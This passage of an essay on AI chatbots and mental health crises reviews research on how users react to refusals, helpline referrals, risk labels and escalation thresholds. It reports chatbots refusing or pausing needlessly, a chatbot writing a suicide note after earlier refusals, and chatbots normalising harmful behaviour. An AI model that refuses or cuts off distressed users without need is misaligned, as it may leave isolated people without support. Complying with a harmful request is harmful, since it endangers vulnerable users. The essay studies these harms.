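*From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026) similarly argues that a teenager talking about their distress for the first time may take a standard helpline referral as a sign that nobody wants to listen, and may be slower to ask for help again.

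There is a little evidence on how people react to chatbot refusals. Tang and colleagues surveyed 32 chatbot users and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. Only 13 of the users had experienced a refusal while seeking support. Both groups rated examples of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users averaged 3.64 and professionals 4.07, both close to the neutral score of 4. Most of the examples came from complaints people had posted online, so typical refusals may do less harm.

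The interviewed users responded in different ways. One, who lived ten minutes from a crisis centre, was angry at first but later decided that ChatGPT had been right to send him for help. Another understood why the chatbot had refused but still felt that nobody could help. A third switched to Gemini. After a user switches, the first company can no longer tell if they get worse, and the new chatbot may have no record of their earlier distress.

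One user preferred blunt refusals to tactful changes of subject because with a refusal she could at least tell what had happened. Her preference is a reason for OpenAI to tell users when it switches them to a different model in a sensitive conversation.

A chatbot may also comply with a request it first refused. ChatGPT twice refused to write a suicide note for Sophie Rottenberg, then wrote one when she asked a third time.

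Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, asked 53 American adults what they did after turning to AI in a mental health crisis. Sixty per cent took a constructive step, such as using a coping technique, seeking professional care or talking to a friend or relative. Another 16% went to sleep, which the researchers take as a sign that the immediate danger had eased. However, only four participants had been actively suicidal, and 79% were satisfied with the chatbot. People who had worse experiences may have been less likely to take part. The survey also covered whole conversations, so it can't show the effect of a refusal or pause.

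A pause is probably most harmful to people who have nobody else to talk to. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 16.3% said AI was the only support they used, and 70% of this group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Grow Therapy's needless interruptions affected people who already had a therapist, but the same mistake in a general-purpose chatbot could leave someone with no support.

### Whether people use the help they are shown

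Koko's trial is the best test of what people do with a list of crisis services. Software, with help from human moderators in uncertain cases, flagged 1,580 users as possibly in crisis, and the app showed all of them the list. About half had been randomly assigned to an extra step, in which the app asked how likely they were to use the services and responded to the worries of those who hesitated. For example, it told people who feared the police that fewer than 1% of calls to crisis lines lead to an emergency visit.

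Only 41.3% of the flagged users answered a follow-up survey, typically about 11 hours later. Among respondents, 39.8% of those who saw only the list said they had used a service, compared with 48.9% of those who got the extra step. If none of the non-respondents had used a service, the figures would be 16.1% and 20.5%. On that cautious assumption, the extra step would lead one more person to use a service for every 23 flagged users. One of the three researchers co-founded Koko.

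Among users who saw only the list, about three times as many contacted a text line as a phone line. People who are already typing may find it easier to keep typing, so a chatbot might do better to offer a text service first.

Chatbot users may be less willing than Koko users to contact a helpline. None of the 53 people in Ajmani and colleagues' survey reported contacting one, even when the chatbot repeatedly suggested it. One became frustrated with the repetition and went to sleep. *Mental health crises and help seeking among US adults in 2024* found that US adults who sought help in a crisis were less likely to contact 988 (17.5%) than to turn to health care providers (53.2%).

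Search engines have displayed helpline notices for years, with little evidence that they work. Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019), in *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, found no link between seeing a notice and later searching less about suicide, though searches don't reliably show whether anyone called. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* is more encouraging, because many people called a national hotline through an advertisement even though a standard hotline banner was probably on the same page. How a service presents help may therefore matter as much as whether it presents help at all.

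Suggesting that users talk to a friend may also work better than suggesting a professional. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, people whose chatbot more often suggested talking to a friend, relative or peer were more likely to have contacted someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.00). Suggestions of professional or crisis support had no detectable link with contacting a professional. People with supportive friends may be more likely to get and follow suggestions to talk to them, so this doesn't prove that the suggestions led people to make contact.

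Contacting a helpline may not lead to further care. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* describes a study of 654 callers whom an American crisis line had referred to health care. Of these, 41.9% followed through, including 76.7% of those already in treatment but only 26.1% of the rest. The review rates the study as at high risk of bias, but the gap suggests that handoffs are hardest for people who are not already in treatment.

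Some people avoid crisis lines because they fear an unwanted visit from the police. Tang and colleagues note that a line may trace a person's location or send officers if it believes danger is imminent. They also cite news reports of families who asked for mental health help and got a harmful police response, especially in marginalised communities. These reports make the fear understandable, but they don't measure how often such visits cause harm or save lives. Koko reassured users that visits are rare, but a chatbot company could say the same only if visits were also rare among its own escalations.

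### What a lasting risk label would involve

A risk label could record the kind of danger the service suspected, the date, the message that raised the concern, whether a reviewer agreed and what the service did next. The company's staff and contractors might be able to see it. A court could order the company to hand it over, a buyer could acquire it with the company, and a hacker could steal it. The label would be easier to misuse than a long conversation because anyone with access could search for it. It would also look like a professional judgement, even if software had assigned it and most of the software's flags were wrong.

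Companies can also expose private conversations by accident. In March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because a bug had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. The company said the first message of a new conversation might also have been visible to someone else. Either could be enough to show that a person had asked about suicide. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned people against using ChatGPT as a therapist because of privacy concerns, according to Scientific American.

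A service should ask for consent before a user confides anything, since someone in a crisis is poorly placed to weigh the consequences. Clinicians already explain the limits of confidentiality this way. One told Tang and colleagues that she informs all her patients that she must act if she becomes very concerned that they will kill themselves. A chatbot could also explain when a person may read a conversation and whom the company might contact.

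Users would also need to see the label and be able to challenge it. Koko let flagged users report a mistake, and 281 of the 1,580 said they weren't in crisis. But among those who answered the follow-up survey, 40.7% said they had since used a crisis service, so some of the denials may have been untrue. A service therefore shouldn't automatically delete a label when a user objects. It could record the objection, ask a person to review the case and, unless the danger seemed immediate, use only gentle measures in the meantime.

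Each risk label should expire, perhaps after several weeks. ChatGPT's notes on earlier signs of risk expire too. The company would also have to delete copies in reviewers' notes and contractors' systems. To keep old cases for testing its software, it could ask users' permission and remove their names.

### What a false alarm costs at each tier

Doing nothing can be much worse than any of these harms, because a missed crisis can end in death. A chatbot that carries on as usual can also do harm. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 54.0% of participants said a chatbot had encouraged or normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to other people or reinforced an unfounded belief. Among those with active suicidal thoughts, 66.7% said so. People can also forgive an intervention. The professional whose clients felt betrayed said she could hope to rebuild their trust, though she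 doubted that an AI could do the same.

The right threshold depends on the response. Let p be the chance that a flagged user is at risk, B the benefit of the response to someone who is, and H its harm to someone who isn't. The response does more good than harm on average if pB is greater than (1 − p)H, that is, if p is greater than H ÷ (B + H).

Suppose a gentle question does 99 times as much good to someone at risk as harm to someone who isn't, and a call to a relative does only four times as much. The service should then ask the question whenever the chance of danger is above 1%, but call only when it is above 20%. In the imaginary test from the first section, 12% of flags are correct, so with these invented ratios a flag would justify the question but not the call.

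B is the net benefit, so it must also account for any harm to people who really are at risk. If a response frightens so many of them into silence that it does more harm than good, even certainty that a user is at risk cannot justify it.

| Response | Cost to someone who isn't at risk | How it could harm someone who is |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle question | Brief annoyance | They may feel judged and deny the danger |
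| Helpline number | Irritation, especially if the chatbot repeats it | They may feel dismissed |
| Switch to another model | An unexplained change of tone | They may lose trust in the chatbot |
| Human review | A stranger reads private messages | They may confide less in future |
| Paused chat | They can't use the service | They may lose their only support |
| Call to a relative | Embarrassment or a family quarrel | The relative may be part of the problem |

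A call to a relative is the hardest response to undo. In Ajmani and colleagues' survey, 40% of people had turned to AI after a distressing event in a relationship. One person's only support was the boyfriend they were having problems with. Another was distressed about their LGBTQ+ identity, hadn't come out to family or friends and lived in a homophobic area. Alerting the boyfriend in the first case or the family in the second could have made the situation worse.

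Letting users choose their contact in advance reduces this danger, but a partner who seemed a good choice months earlier may be the cause of the crisis. Before each alert, the service could ask whether the contact is still safe to call. If the user says no, it would need to offer someone else, such as a trained counsellor.
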